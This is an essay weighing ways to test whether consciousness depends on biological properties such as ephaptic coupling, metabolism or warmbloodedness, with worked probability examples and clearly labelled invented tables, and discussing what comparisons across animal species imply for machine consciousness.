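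Continuity can't be enough for consciousness, since anaesthetised brains and laptops also have continuous fields. Hunt's general resonance theory adds that the fields have to oscillate in a coordinated way. This makes the proposal more plausible, but the coordination then provides most of the explanation, and it is less clear why a field has to be involved.

Hunt and Jones also point out that doctors can alter a person's experience by applying magnetic or electric fields to the head, and infer that the brain's own fields must have effects too. This inference is weak because magnetic stimulation typically induces a field of about 100 volts per metre in the brain, enough to make neurons fire, while the brain's own fields seldom exceed a few volts per metre. Experiments are needed to determine whether such weak fields have any effect.

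### Evidence that fields affect firing

Some of the best evidence comes from Dominique Durand's laboratory at Case Western Reserve University. In 2019, Chiang and colleagues studied slow waves of activity in slices of mouse hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The waves travelled at about 0.1 metres per second, even when the researchers blocked the synapses. When they cut a slice completely in two, the wave crossed the cut and continued at the same speed, but it no longer crossed once the gap reached 400 micrometres.

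Neither synapses nor the channels that join neighbouring cells can carry a wave across a cut, and drifting ions would be far too slow. When the researchers applied an opposing electric field, the wave stopped, which is strong evidence that a field was carrying it. The *Journal of Physiology* asked them to replicate the result before publication, and they did.

Another experiment from the same laboratory gave similar results with seizure-like waves. The researchers warned that the cortex might behave differently, because hippocampal neurons lie in dense, regular layers. The laboratory has since reported ephaptic effects in cortical tissue and in anaesthetised rats.

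Coupling can also act quickly and over short distances. Han and colleagues found in 2020 that the electric field of a single nerve fibre in the mouse cerebellum could silence more than a hundred neighbouring cells for several milliseconds. In fruit flies, neurons that share a sensory hair on the antenna inhibit one another without synapses, which may help the fly tell mixed odours apart.

Koch doubted the size and statistical reliability of the effect that Chiang and colleagues reported. Hunt and Jones reply that too many experiments now agree for the results to be flukes. They seem to be right about ephaptic coupling, but none of these experiments connects it to consciousness. Strong coupling is evidently not enough for consciousness, because it occurs during the slow waves typical of deep sleep and in the cerebellum, and people can lose most of the cerebellum and remain conscious. Some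 amount of coupling in the right place might still be necessary.

Researchers have also tried interfering with the fields directly. In 1951, Karl Lashley and colleagues put strips of gold foil on one monkey's visual cortex and gold pins into another's, expecting the metal to short-circuit any large-scale field. Both monkeys could still recognise the patterns they had learned. Roger Sperry later got similar results in cats with metal wires and insulating plates. These experiments tested an older theory, on which the shape of the field matches the shape a person sees, and the results might be compatible with a theory about rhythms. Still, anyone who thinks vision depends on a continuous field has to explain why disrupting it made so little difference.

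### Birch's test using myelin

Birch proposes testing whether consciousness depends on ephaptic coupling by comparing animals with different amounts of myelin, a fatty sheath that electrically insulates many nerve fibres. This insulation inhibits the coupling, so if consciousness depends on it, animals with heavily myelinated brains, such as whales and elephants, should show fewer markers of consciousness.

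Large brains tend to contain proportionally more myelin. Most myelin is in the white matter, which consists largely of long fibres, while the grey matter contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses. Zhang and Sejnowski compared 59 mammal species in 2000 and found that the volume of white matter in the cortex grows roughly as the volume of grey matter to the power of 1.23. A cortex with 1,000 times as much grey matter as another would therefore have about 4,900 times as much white matter.

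The prediction about markers looks false. Bottlenose dolphins, which are toothed whales, can recognise by sight an object they have examined only by echolocation. In 2006, an Asian elephant used a mirror to find a mark on her own head. This evidence is weak, though, because recognising objects across the senses is close to only one of Birch's three abilities, and very large animals are hard to test on the others.

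A more basic problem is that the amount of myelin in a brain may be a poor measure of its ephaptic coupling. According to the studies that Hunt and Jones review, coupling occurs among uninsulated neurons packed closely together, as in the hippocampus, the cerebellum, the retina and the nerves for smell. It may be especially strong where cells line up in parallel, as many do in the cortex. A large brain's extra myelin is mostly elsewhere, around the long fibres that connect distant regions.

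Myelin may not prevent coupling in the long fibres. In a 2021 model by Schmidt and colleagues, ephaptic coupling between myelinated fibres partly explains why people respond sooner to more intense stimuli. This is only a model, but it makes the amount of myelin an even less certain guide to the amount of coupling.

The spacing of neurons might be a better one. If we treat a neuron as a pair of opposite charges close together, its field strength E falls with the cube of the distance r:

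E ∝ 1/r³

Including white matter, an elephant's cerebral cortex weighs about 2.8 kilograms and has about 5.6 billion neurons, while a human's weighs about 1.2 kilograms and has about 16 billion. The elephant has about 15 percent as many neurons per gram, and they are about 1.9 times as far apart. If the cells were otherwise alike, the electric field each neuron exerts on its neighbour would be about 15 percent as strong as in a human.

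Elephant neurons are larger than human neurons, and the combined field of many aligned neurons weakens more slowly with distance than a single neuron's field. An elephant also has about 250 billion neurons in its cerebellum, several times as many as a person. So elephants could have either less or more ephaptic coupling than people, depending on which part of the brain matters, and Hunt and Jones's hypothesis doesn't settle that.

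Researchers could measure coupling in the grey matter directly, for example by repeating the cut-slice experiment on several species and comparing the widest gap a wave can cross. The best species to compare would have brains of similar size but different amounts of coupling, so that size could not explain a difference in markers.

Even with good measurements, we wouldn't know how much coupling consciousness requires. It can't require more than people have, because people are conscious, but nobody has said what the minimum is. Without that figure, Birch's prediction that markers become fewer as myelin increases is about a correlation, and testing it wouldn't directly test whether coupling is necessary.

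Hunt and Jones may not accept the necessity claim. According to general resonance theory, all matter has a very rudimentary consciousness, and the theory implies that an artificial brain with the right fields would have a mind. If so, an animal with weak coupling might be conscious in a simpler way, and researchers would need markers of how complex its experience is, which differ from markers of whether it has any.

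### Quantum tunnelling and the use of direct tests

In 1992, the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles proposed that consciousness influences the brain through quantum tunnelling, in which a particle gets through a barrier without enough energy to go over it. Neurons communicate by releasing chemicals from small sacs called vesicles, and a signal reaching a synapse often fails to trigger a release. Beck and Eccles suggested that a tunnelling particle triggers the release, and that the conscious mind can slightly raise the probability of a release.

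Eccles, a dualist, divided the cortex into about 40 million bundles of neurons and paired each with its own unit of experience, which he called a psychon. This view differs greatly from most biological naturalism, but biologists can still test whether quantum tunnelling triggers neurotransmitter release.

In a standard approximation, the probability that a particle tunnels through a barrier is

P ≈ exp(−2d√(2m(V − E)) / ħ)

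Here d is the width of the barrier, m is the particle's mass, V − E is the extra energy it would need to get over the barrier, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Temperature does not appear in the formula, so if pure tunnelling triggered the release of chemicals, cooling a synapse would not change how often they were released. Ordinary chemical reactions speed up with warmth, because more molecules have the energy to get over the barrier. A reaction whose rate doubles with every 10 °C rise would be four times as fast at 37 °C as at 17 °C.

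Experiments show that release does depend on temperature, so the original model is wrong. Danko Georgiev and James Glazebrook reviewed the physical and physiological evidence against it in 2014.

This was not a cluster test, because it didn't require comparing species or agreeing on markers. People are conscious, so any biological process that is necessary for consciousness must occur in them. Showing that a process doesn't occur in people would therefore show that it isn't necessary. Finding a conscious animal that lacks the process would show the same thing, but people could doubt that the animal is conscious. Experimenters usually study synapses from other species, but the machinery for releasing chemicals is very similar across species.

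Refuting Beck and Eccles's mechanism would not refute every similar theory. In *The quantum physics of synaptic communication via the SNARE protein complex*, Georgiev and Glazebrook (2018) offer a "molecular upgrade" of the model that replaces its unidentified particle with a Davydov soliton, a packet of vibrational energy that can travel along a protein without spreading out. The soliton twists part of the SNARE proteins, which then zip together and make the vesicle release its contents. Because vibrations assist the tunnelling, release can depend on temperature. They calculate how often release should occur, so experimenters can test this version directly too.

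Ephaptic coupling could also fail a direct test, if the electric fields in human grey matter are too weak to affect how neurons fire, but metabolism can't, because we already know that human brains have it.

### Why comparing species cannot test metabolism

Every living animal has a metabolism, so there is no group without one to compare. The nearest exception is a dried-out tardigrade, a microscopic animal that can survive for years with its metabolism almost at a standstill, but all its other activity stops too. People lose consciousness within about ten seconds if blood stops reaching the brain. This doesn't help test whether consciousness depends on metabolism itself, because their neurons also soon stop working normally, so a computational functionalist would expect them to lose consciousness as much as a biological naturalist would.

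The claim is that consciousness requires a metabolism, not that it requires a fast one. A hummingbird uses energy much faster than a sloth for its size, but both animals have a metabolism.

In the 2025 version of his essay, Birch writes that if biological naturalists' testable hypotheses failed, falling back on a property that all living things share, such as metabolism, would be "a rather desperate, last-ditch attempt to salvage a position".

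De Weerd agrees that this would be bad practice if the only reason for it were loyalty to biological naturalism, but he thinks the description is unfair to Godfrey-Smith, who has independent reasons for thinking that metabolism matters. The dates support de Weerd, since Godfrey-Smith published his case in 2016, nine years before Birch's essay, and can't have been retreating from the failure of tests that Birch had not yet proposed. His case may still be a bad one, but we have to look at his reasons to find out.

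Godfrey-Smith thinks consciousness seems so hard to explain partly because people picture the brain as a computer made of dead matter. A description of the brain's computations leaves out most of what living cells do, and he thinks some of those details are needed to explain consciousness. He also recommends explaining what it is to have a point of view, which he considers easier to study scientifically than consciousness as philosophers usually describe it.

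A cell must take in energy and materials to survive, and a boundary separates it from its surroundings. Events can therefore be good or bad for the cell, and it can sense and respond to some of them. This is a long way from experience, but the cell has something of a point of view. Nervous systems consist of such cells, and Godfrey-Smith thinks that both their metabolism and their large-scale patterns of activity help to explain how animals came to have richer points of view.

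This is a reasonable account of why metabolism might matter, but it doesn't show that only metabolism could play that role. Someone could build a robot that has to find its own fuel and repair its own parts, and events would be good or bad for it in at least a similar sense. Bacteria have metabolisms and boundaries, and they sense their surroundings, so unless they are conscious, the account also has to include something that animals have and bacteria lack.

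### Birch's revised view

In his 2026 revision, Birch says that the bare claim that metabolism is necessary for consciousness is untestable. But a theory that explains why metabolism is necessary will include other properties, and some of those will vary among animals. Researchers can test the theory by comparing species with and without the properties that vary.

Godfrey-Smith's views offer an example, because he also suggests that consciousness depends on rhythmic electrical activity in the brain. Suppose that, on some theory, metabolism matters because it supports certain rhythms that are necessary for consciousness. If several animals without the rhythms had strong clusters of markers, that would be evidence against the theory and would undermine this reason for thinking that metabolism is necessary.

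Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the theory T has a probability of 0.3. If T is true, metabolism is necessary (N). If T is false, metabolism might still be necessary for some unknown reason, with a probability of 0.1. The overall probability that metabolism is necessary is then

P(N) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

Now suppose researchers find a strong cluster in an animal without the rhythms, and that this is ten times less likely if T is true than if it is false. The probability of T falls to about 0.04, and the new probability that metabolism is necessary is

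0.041 + 0.959 × 0.1 ≈ 0.14

More animals of this kind could bring it close to 0.1, but not below, because we learn nothing from them about the unknown reasons. Comparing species can therefore remove most of the support for the claim about metabolism without testing that claim directly, and leave us with no particular reason to believe it.

This works only if the theory implies that the other property is necessary. If Godfrey-Smith said only that rhythms often help, animals without them would be no great problem for his view. The property also has to vary enough across species. Hunt and Jones quote the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, who argues that evolution has preserved brain oscillations because they do something useful. If mammals all have much the same rhythms, researchers will have to look at more distant relatives, such as insects and octopuses.

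### Arguing from the structure of experience

Biological naturalists can also argue for a candidate property without comparing species. De Weerd describes a strategy of building explanatory bridges, which starts from a structural feature of experience, such as its unity. For example, a person at a café sees a friend, hears music and tastes coffee as parts of a single experience.

1. A biological property X explains why experience has feature Y.
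2. Every possible experience has feature Y.
3. Therefore nothing without X, or something very similar, can be conscious.

Milinkovic and Aru use an argument of this kind for their biological style of computation. They say that brains have inseparable levels and also combine continuous changes, such as gradual shifts in voltage, with discrete events, such as a neuron firing. They think these two properties help explain why our experience is unified, richly varied, coherent over time and sensitive to context. A digital computer has neither property, so they conclude that it can't have experiences like that, and probably can't have any at all.

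The strategy only has to explain why experience is unified, which is more manageable than explaining why there is any experience at all. It could also work for properties that all animals share, which the cluster-approach can't test.

But even if a biological property explains a feature of consciousness, something very different might also produce that feature, just as hot-air balloons fly without wings. The argument needs a further premise that rules this out. Unity already has rival explanations. Hunt and Jones attribute it to electric fields, and a global workspace theorist could attribute it to broadcasting, which a computer could do. Until someone shows that the biological explanation is right and the others are wrong, the unity of human experience gives little reason to think that a computer couldn't have unified experience too.

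De Weerd mainly objects to the claim that every experience is unified. Philosophers disagree about whether all experience has to be. If some experience is not unified, a system without Milinkovic and Aru's biological properties might still be conscious in a disunified way.

The usual example of experience that may not be unified is split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In some experiments, what one half of such a patient's brain has seen seems to be unavailable to the other. Some researchers conclude that the patient has two streams of experience. But each stream could itself be unified, in which case every experience would still belong to a unified whole.

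Very simple experiences are a more serious difficulty for the argument. If an animal's entire experience were one faint ache, it would be unified in the trivial sense that there is nothing else for the ache to be separate from. But the animal wouldn't need to combine colours with shapes or sights with sounds, so it wouldn't need whatever does this in people. X therefore isn't necessary for unity if "unity" includes this trivial kind. If "unity" instead means the combining of many different elements, some experiences may not have it.

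It is also hard to see how anyone could show that a feature belongs to all possible experience. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, discusses ten features that might be essential to consciousness and argues against relying on introspection or on the concept of consciousness to show that they are essential. People can learn from introspection at most what their own experience is like. If all of it is unified, that might be a fact about human brains rather than about consciousness in general.

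A weaker conclusion may still follow. If X is the only thing that could unify experience, then any conscious system without X has disunified experience. De Weerd points out that we would then learn something about what a conscious machine's experience could be like, but not whether any machine is conscious. He adds that the disunity might not matter much morally, since pain that isn't integrated with the rest of a system's experience would presumably still be bad.

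Researchers could also test an argument about unity in animals, as Birch suggests for metabolism. Birds have no corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the human cortex, and pigeons that learn to recognise something using only one eye sometimes fail to recognise it with the other. If a biological property unifies experience, animals with more of it should be better at combining what different parts of their brains have learned. Milinkovic and Aru would have to say how to measure the inseparability of levels in a pigeon's brain before anyone could test this prediction.

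## Does a correlation show that biology matters, or only what it computes?

Suppose zoologists tested thousands of species and found markers of consciousness concentrated in mammals and birds. Humphrey could count that as support for his view, but a computational functionalist could accept every result. Signals travel faster in a warm brain, and mammals and birds have far more neurons than reptiles of the same size. So they would probably do better on tests of learning even if warmth mattered to consciousness only because it allows faster or larger computation.

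In a case of mediation, a biological property matters to consciousness only through its effect on what the brain computes. For example, if warmth matters only because it helps a brain compute, a computer that performed the same computation without the warmth could be conscious.

Birch therefore holds that we should conclude that biology matters only if consciousness depends on the biological property and the property's effects on computation don't explain that dependence well. We can call the second requirement the mediation condition.

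### Why the mediation condition is hard to meet

Every marker is something an animal does by processing information. In trace conditioning, the brain must register a tone, keep a record of it through the silence that follows and trigger a blink at the right moment. A biological property can change the result only by changing one of these steps. So whenever a property affects a marker, the effect can be explained in terms of processing, without mentioning consciousness.

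Human reports have the same limitation. When a volunteer says she saw a red square, her brain has turned some internal state into speech, and the experimenters hear only the speech.

Comparing warm and cold animals whose brains compute the same things would not show whether biology matters apart from computation. Perfectly matched animals would behave identically, so there would be no difference in markers to explain. With an imperfect match, any difference in markers might come from a computation the researchers had failed to match.

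It is also unclear what counts as computation. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* objects that philosophers disagree about this and that their accounts tend to make computation pervasive. If almost any orderly physical process is a computation, then everything warmth does to a brain is an effect on computation, and no discovery could meet the mediation condition. A narrower definition would make the condition easier to meet, but a functionalist might reply that it leaves out the computations that matter. The two sides would have to agree on a definition before seeing the results.

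### Warmth and the number of neurons

The most obvious computational explanation is that warm-blooded animals have more neurons. In *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022) counted the neurons of 107 species of lizards, snakes and turtles and 37 species of birds, and added earlier counts to reach 251 species. On average, birds had about 21 times as many neurons as expected for a reptile of the same weight, and mammals had about 20 times as many.

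| Animal | Warm-blooded? | Body weight | Neurons in the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nile crocodile | No | 90 kg | 83 million |
| Asian water monitor | No | 3.9 kg | 78 million |
| Golden hamster | Yes | 168 g | 84 million |
| King quail | Yes | 44 g | 80 million |
| Goldcrest | Yes | 4.5 g | 164 million |

Kverková and colleagues suggest that warmbloodedness made it possible to support the extra neurons. Neurons use a lot of energy even at rest, so an animal that survives by saving energy can't support many of them. If an animal already burns a lot of food to keep warm, adding neurons raises its energy use by a smaller percentage.

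An invented survey of 200 species shows how neuron number could account for a correlation between warmth and markers.

| | Species | Species with a strong cluster of markers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-blooded, many neurons | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| Warm-blooded, few neurons | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Cold-blooded, many neurons | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Cold-blooded, few neurons | 90 | 9 | 10% |

Of the 100 warm-blooded species, 66 have a strong cluster, compared with 17 of the 100 cold-blooded ones, and the correlation between being warm-blooded and having a strong cluster is 0.50. But the correlation disappears once we hold neuron number fixed, because warm-blooded and cold-blooded animals are equally likely to have a strong cluster among species with many neurons, and also among species with few.

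Real animals would allow a rough version of this comparison. The crocodile, monitor, hamster and quail all have about 80 million neurons. If the hamster and the quail showed strong clusters while the crocodile and the monitor did poorly on the same tests, the total number of neurons couldn't explain the difference.

A functionalist could still object that the neurons may be in different parts of the brain. Birds have about 17 times as many forebrain neurons as reptiles of the same weight, and mammals have about 9 times as many. In the cerebellum, birds have about 45 times as many and mammals about 69 times as many. Two brains with the same total can therefore have very different numbers of neurons in the forebrain. The crocodile may also need more of its neurons just to control its body, which is over 500 times as heavy as the hamster's.

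Fish would be useful additions because some have many brain cells without being warm-blooded. Estienne, Simion and colleagues (2024), in *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*, studied a wrasse, *Choerodon anchorago*, that breaks open shellfish by slamming them against rocks or coral. It has more brain cells than a hamster of nearly twice its weight. The cleaner wrasse, which did well on the two-plate test, weighs about 1.6 grams and has about 46 million brain cells. These counts include cells other than neurons, and the team examined only three or four fish of each species.

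### When the count is a poor measure of computation

Some biologists doubt that warmth and neurons are so closely connected. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, point out that various cold-blooded fish have densely packed neurons. Fossil evidence also suggests that some dinosaur lineages were warm-blooded for about 150 million years but kept small brains. Kverková and colleagues themselves found that neuron numbers rose sharply only four times: in early mammals, in early birds, in monkeys and apes, and in a group of birds that includes parrots and owls. The last two increases occurred in animals that were already warm-blooded.

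This is a good reason to doubt that warmth by itself produces extra neurons, but the functionalist doesn't need it to. If something else, such as parental care, led to both warmth and larger brains, holding neuron number fixed could still remove the correlation between warmth and markers. Neuron number would then not be mediating an effect of warmth, but the result would support Humphrey's view no more than mediation would.

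A more serious problem for both sides is that neuron number predicts animals' cognitive abilities only roughly, as Caspar and colleagues stress. Body weight alone accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in forebrain neuron number among mammals. Controlling for neuron number doesn't fully control for what a brain can compute, so a misleading correlation can remain.

Suppose, for illustration, that warmth (W) and marker scores (M) each have a correlation of 0.7 with a brain's true computing capacity, and that warmth and markers have no other connection. The correlation between them is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If researchers could hold computing capacity fixed, it would fall to zero. But they have to use neuron number (N) instead, and suppose that its correlation with capacity is 0.8. Its correlation with warmth, and also with markers, is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The standard formula for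 a correlation between W and M with N held fixed is

r(W, M | N) = (r(W, M) − r(W, N) × r(N, M)) / √((1 − r(W, N)²)(1 − r(N, M)²))

which gives

(0.49 − 0.56²) / (1 − 0.56²) ≈ 0.26

The remaining 0.26 in this example comes entirely from using an imperfect measure of computation, though a biological naturalist might take it as a sign that warmth does something beyond computation.

Biologists have methods for separating direct from indirect effects when they can measure the variables. In *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025) found that warmer bodies and larger newborns go with larger brains across 1,059 species, after allowing for body size and shared ancestry. They then compared ten possible patterns of cause and effect among birds and mammals. In the patterns that best fitted the data, body temperature had a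 direct effect on brain size, but resting metabolic rate did not.

A similar analysis could include warmth, several measures of computing power and the markers. But a "direct" effect of warmth would only be one that did not pass through anything the researchers had measured. It might still pass through the speed of the neurons or the way they connect. Testing the same lizard warm and then cool would hold its number of neurons fixed, but its neurons would also be faster when it was warm.

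### How much a positive result is worth

Because functionalists also expect warm-blooded animals to do well, a correlation does little to favour either side. Suppose a clean correlation between warmth and markers has a probability of 0.8 if the biological naturalist is right about warmth, and 0.6 if the functionalist is right. These numbers are only illustrative. If we begin by giving the biological naturalist's view a probability of 0.2, the correlation raises it to

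(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.25

The result favours biological naturalism by a ratio of only four to three. Raising its probability above one half would take five independent findings of this strength, but full warmbloodedness has evolved only twice.

A correlation that persisted after researchers controlled for computation could be stronger evidence for biological naturalism than an uncontrolled one. If it has a probability of 0.4 under biological naturalism and 0.1 under functionalism, finding it would raise the probability of biological naturalism from 0.2 to 0.5. But the 0.1 assumes good measures of computation. If the measures are so rough that a correlation would remain with probability 0.3 even if functionalism is true, the probability of biological naturalism rises only to 0.25, the same as without any controls.

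Better measurements of the brain might therefore help more than testing another thousand mammals.

### Klatzmann and Doerig's dilemma

Klatzmann and Doerig raise a problem that better measurements wouldn't solve. They divide biological naturalism into two types. On Type A views, a machine could in principle process information exactly as a brain does, but only the brain would be conscious. On Type B views, biology matters because it allows information processing that no machine could reproduce.

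Klatzmann and Doerig consider Type A views untestable, and their imaginary patient with a chip in place of some brain tissue illustrates why. They also cite a real case from 2021, in which researchers implanted electrodes in a blind patient's visual cortex and the patient reported simple visual experiences. They argue that, on a Type A view, the patient might have made these reports without having the experiences, because the implant wasn't biological. This case is less persuasive than the imaginary one because the electrodes only stimulated living neurons, so most biological naturalists could accept the patient's reports.

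Type A views also undermine the prediction that the cluster-approach tests. If consciousness required warmth but a cold brain could do all the same processing, a cold animal could pass every test for consciousness without being conscious. The markers would then be unreliable, and we would have no reason to expect them to concentrate in warm-blooded animals.

Type B views do make testable predictions, but their supporters have to show both that the processing is unique to biology and that it matters for consciousness. Klatzmann and Doerig think current proposals support at most one of these claims. For example, experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals arriving at their branches, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't do the relevant part of this.

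Another example is that neurons vary continuously, while digital computers work in discrete steps. When a computer simulates a chaotic system, the tiny errors from these steps grow until the simulation no longer follows the original. The atmosphere is chaotic, yet computer models capture the size, speed and formation of hurricanes. To use continuity as a reason to doubt machine consciousness, someone would have to identify an aspect of conscious processing that a digital approximation misses and predict how consciousness changes without it.

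Even a successful Type B view might not refute computational functionalism. Klatzmann and Doerig point out that both views would be true if consciousness required only the right information processing and only living things could do it. Biology would then matter only as a way of running a computation, so this combined view isn't biological naturalism in the sense used here.

### Schwitzgebel's two kinds of biological naturalism

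Schwitzgebel draws a similar distinction in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026). He focuses on "broad-brush" abilities, which are either easy to observe from outside or depend on large-scale mechanisms, such as long-term memory. On Flavour One, consciousness requires some broad-brush ability that ordinary computers can't have. On Flavour Two, a computer could match a conscious animal in all these abilities and still lack the low-level processes that consciousness requires.

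The two distinctions come apart where biology makes a difference only to fine details of processing.

| What biology contributes | Klatzmann and Doerig | Schwitzgebel |
|---|---|---|
| Unique processing that produces broad-brush abilities | Type B | Flavour One |
| Unique processing only at a fine level of detail | Type B | Flavour Two |
| No unique processing | Type A | Flavour Two |

Trace conditioning, reversal learning and play are coarse-grained abilities, so the cluster-approach is best suited to views in the top row. It is less suited to views in the middle row, because an animal without the fine-grained processing those views require might learn just as well as one that has it. These views may still be testable in humans, for example by comparing fine details of brain activity when people do and don't notice a stimulus.

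Schwitzgebel doesn't rule out either flavour, though he finds neither very compelling. He objects to Flavour One because most leading scientific candidates for what consciousness requires, such as a global workspace or the ability to monitor one's own mental states, look like things a computer could have. If frogs are conscious, a defender of Flavour One has to argue that no ordinary computer could ever match a frog. Computers still have trouble acting in a complex physical world, but Schwitzgebel thinks they may overcome this.

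His main objection to Flavour Two is that it makes consciousness strangely unimportant to psychology. Two beings could learn, cooperate, talk about themselves and plan for the future equally well even if only one were conscious. He also argues that intelligent life elsewhere in the universe has probably evolved in many materials, and that it would be surprising if only our kind were conscious. Anyone who accepts that some of these materials can support consciousness needs a reason to exclude silicon.

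### Can the mediation condition survive?

Behavioural markers can reveal biology's role only if biology contributes special processing. But that processing would then explain the markers, and a functionalist can count it as computation. So on a strict reading, no correlation with behavioural markers could meet Birch's mediation condition.

But the condition requires only that computation not explain the dependence *well*, so we can compare explanations. Functionalists could say in advance which features of computation they expect to matter, such as the number, speed and connections of neurons in the forebrain. If warmth predicted the markers much better than any of these, that would count against those particular explanations. Functionalists could then propose another feature, but they could not claim to have predicted the result.

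Researchers can therefore still use a weaker form of the mediation condition to test specific computational explanations, but not the general claim that some computational explanation exists.

A position between the two sides, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* calls "organismic functionalism", holds that consciousness requires functions typical of organisms, such as maintaining oneself, regulating the body's internal state and sensing that state. If markers of consciousness correlated more closely with how well animals regulate their bodies than with any measure of computing power, that would count against some forms of computational functionalism. It would not show that the functions require living tissue, since engineers might be able to build a machine that performed them.

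### From warm animals to machines

Even a correlation that met the mediation condition would only be a correlation among animals. De Weerd imagines a researcher who finds that warm-bloodedness correlates with markers across many species and concludes that most AI systems can't be conscious, because they aren't warm-blooded. He thinks this is a mistake, because Humphrey's own explanation is that warmth matters by making the brain's feedback loops fast and stable. If so, a machine would need speed and stability, which it could get in other ways.

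If we take warmth literally, processors in data centres have it too. They often run hotter than any bird, they produce the heat themselves, and a cooling system controls their temperature. Hardly anyone would count this as a step towards consciousness.

The problem is that animals can all do something the same way even when other ways exist. Klatzmann and Doerig note that brains rely on biology to add whole numbers, but calculators don't. A survey of animals would find neurons in every species that can add, but it would be wrong to conclude that addition requires neurons.

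De Weerd suggests adding an account of why the property matters. Different accounts have different implications for machines.

| Why warmth might matter | What a machine would need |
|---|---|
| It speeds up feedback loops | Fast signals |
| It keeps the loops stable | Steady timing |
| It makes more neurons affordable | Enough working parts |
| The metabolism that produces the heat is itself essential | A metabolism, or something very similar |

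Ordinary computers might meet any of the first three requirements. Only the last would exclude them, and a correlation between warmth and markers is no better evidence for that requirement than for the others. A biological naturalist therefore has to explain what the property contributes to consciousness and then argue that nothing in a computer could make the same contribution.

McClelland would ask for a "deep explanation" that makes it intelligible why certain physical processes accompany consciousness. This seems too demanding for some purposes. If we learned that warmth mattered only because it made signals fast, we could stop treating the lack of body heat as an obstacle to machine consciousness, even if we had no idea why consciousness would accompany fast loops. But we couldn't conclude that a machine with fast loops was conscious, and McClelland's demand is harder to avoid if we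 want to draw that conclusion.

If a biological property turned out to matter for its own sake, we would still have to ask which machines could have it. De Weerd cites Brunet and Halina, who argued in 2020 that some molecular machines could reproduce the features of metabolism that Godfrey-Smith considers important. Some neuromorphic chips, which imitate aspects of neurons, communicate in brief spikes, while others use continuous signals. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* recommends judging such hardware on its own merits instead of assuming that it shares the limits of digital computers.

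Researchers can connect brain organoids, small pieces of neural tissue grown in a laboratory, to computers, and de Weerd considers a system that joins one to a language model. Such a system could have living neurons with a metabolism and also perform computations that functionalists associate with consciousness, but the tissue might have little to do with those computations. Comparing animal species can't tell us whether consciousness requires living tissue to do the computing itself, because in animals it always does.

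## Is the method neutral between the two sides?

Neither side has to accept the other's theory of consciousness to use the cluster-approach. A biological naturalist and a computational functionalist can run the same experiments on the same lizards. They need to agree on the markers, but that is easier than agreeing on a theory, because people with very different theories can accept that tending a wound is some evidence that an animal is in pain.

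The method also has advantages over thought experiments. People who imagine a surgeon replacing neurons with chips tend to keep the opinion they started with, whereas a prediction about octopuses can be proved false. If Humphrey writes down beforehand which animals should fail which tests, he can't later adjust the prediction to fit the results. The gaming problem doesn't arise either, because animals haven't learned from human writing how a conscious being behaves.

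The method can also produce evidence against either side. Repeatedly finding strong clusters of markers in animals that lack a candidate biological property counts against that property. If a biological property predicts the markers much better than any measure of computation does, functionalists need to explain why.

### How much each side can lose

A single test doesn't put much at risk for either side. Suppose biological naturalism as a whole has a probability of 0.5, and warmbloodedness holds 15 percent of that, with the rest spread over other properties. As in the earlier illustration, a clean correlation between warmth and markers has a probability of 0.8 if warmth is necessary and 0.6 if functionalism is true. Suppose it is also 0.6 if some other biological property is the necessary one. Finding the correlation then raises the probability of biological naturalism to

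0.5 × (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.6) / (0.5 × (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.6) + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.51

Suppose researchers instead find a strong cluster in a cold-blooded animal, and that this result is ten times less likely if warmth is necessary than if it isn't. The probability of Humphrey's hypothesis falls from 0.075 to about 0.008, but the probability of biological naturalism falls only to 0.46. The test could therefore nearly settle the question about warmth while barely affecting the general dispute.

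Biological naturalists may also have more to lose than to gain, depending on what we should conclude about an animal that lacks markers. *Can a marker approach exclude?* describes two answers. On the symmetry view, held by Birch and others, such an animal probably isn't conscious. On the asymmetry view, held by Schwitzgebel, Kristin Andrews and others, we can't conclude whether it is conscious.

The disagreement depends on what share of conscious species show a given marker, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose 2 percent of unconscious species show the marker. If 90 percent of conscious species show it, failing the test for it divides the odds that a species is conscious by about ten. If only 20 percent of conscious species show it, failing reduces the odds by less than a fifth, although passing still multiplies them by ten. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for trace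 conditioning, because finding out would require knowing which species are conscious.

A cluster test can support warmbloodedness as a candidate property only if cold-blooded animals do badly on it. On the asymmetry view, a bad result is hardly evidence of anything, so the test could count against a candidate property but never really support it.

### Biological naturalists who distrust the markers

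De Weerd gives another reason to doubt that the method is neutral. Many functionalists take their markers from laboratory work on people, and some biological naturalists think this work is a poor guide to which animals are conscious. His examples include Humphrey, who prefers sensory play as a marker, and Godfrey-Smith.

Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, contrasts two views of experience. On the older view, experience is simply what it is like to be a creature that perceives, remembers and acts. Around the turn of the century, many researchers moved to a newer view because experiments suggested that much perception happens without awareness. If so, something extra must make perception conscious, and working memory and attention are popular suggestions. Birch's markers come from the same kind of experiment.

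Godfrey-Smith is more sympathetic to the older approach. He discusses the philosopher David Armstrong's case of a driver on a monotonous road who suddenly "comes to" and realises that they have driven a long way without noticing. People often say the road was outside the driver's experience. Godfrey-Smith thinks it was in the background, along with the hardness of the seat, the driver's mood and the hours since their last meal. If any of these had been different, it would have felt different to be the driver. He calls the whole combination an experiential profile, and attention brings part of it to the front.

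He then provisionally suggests that the breadth of experience evolved before its focus. Working memory and similar refinements arrived later in our own lineage and changed what experience is like, but they didn't create it. If so, an experiment that compares what people notice with what they miss would show what attention and memory add to experience, but not what makes an animal conscious in the first place.

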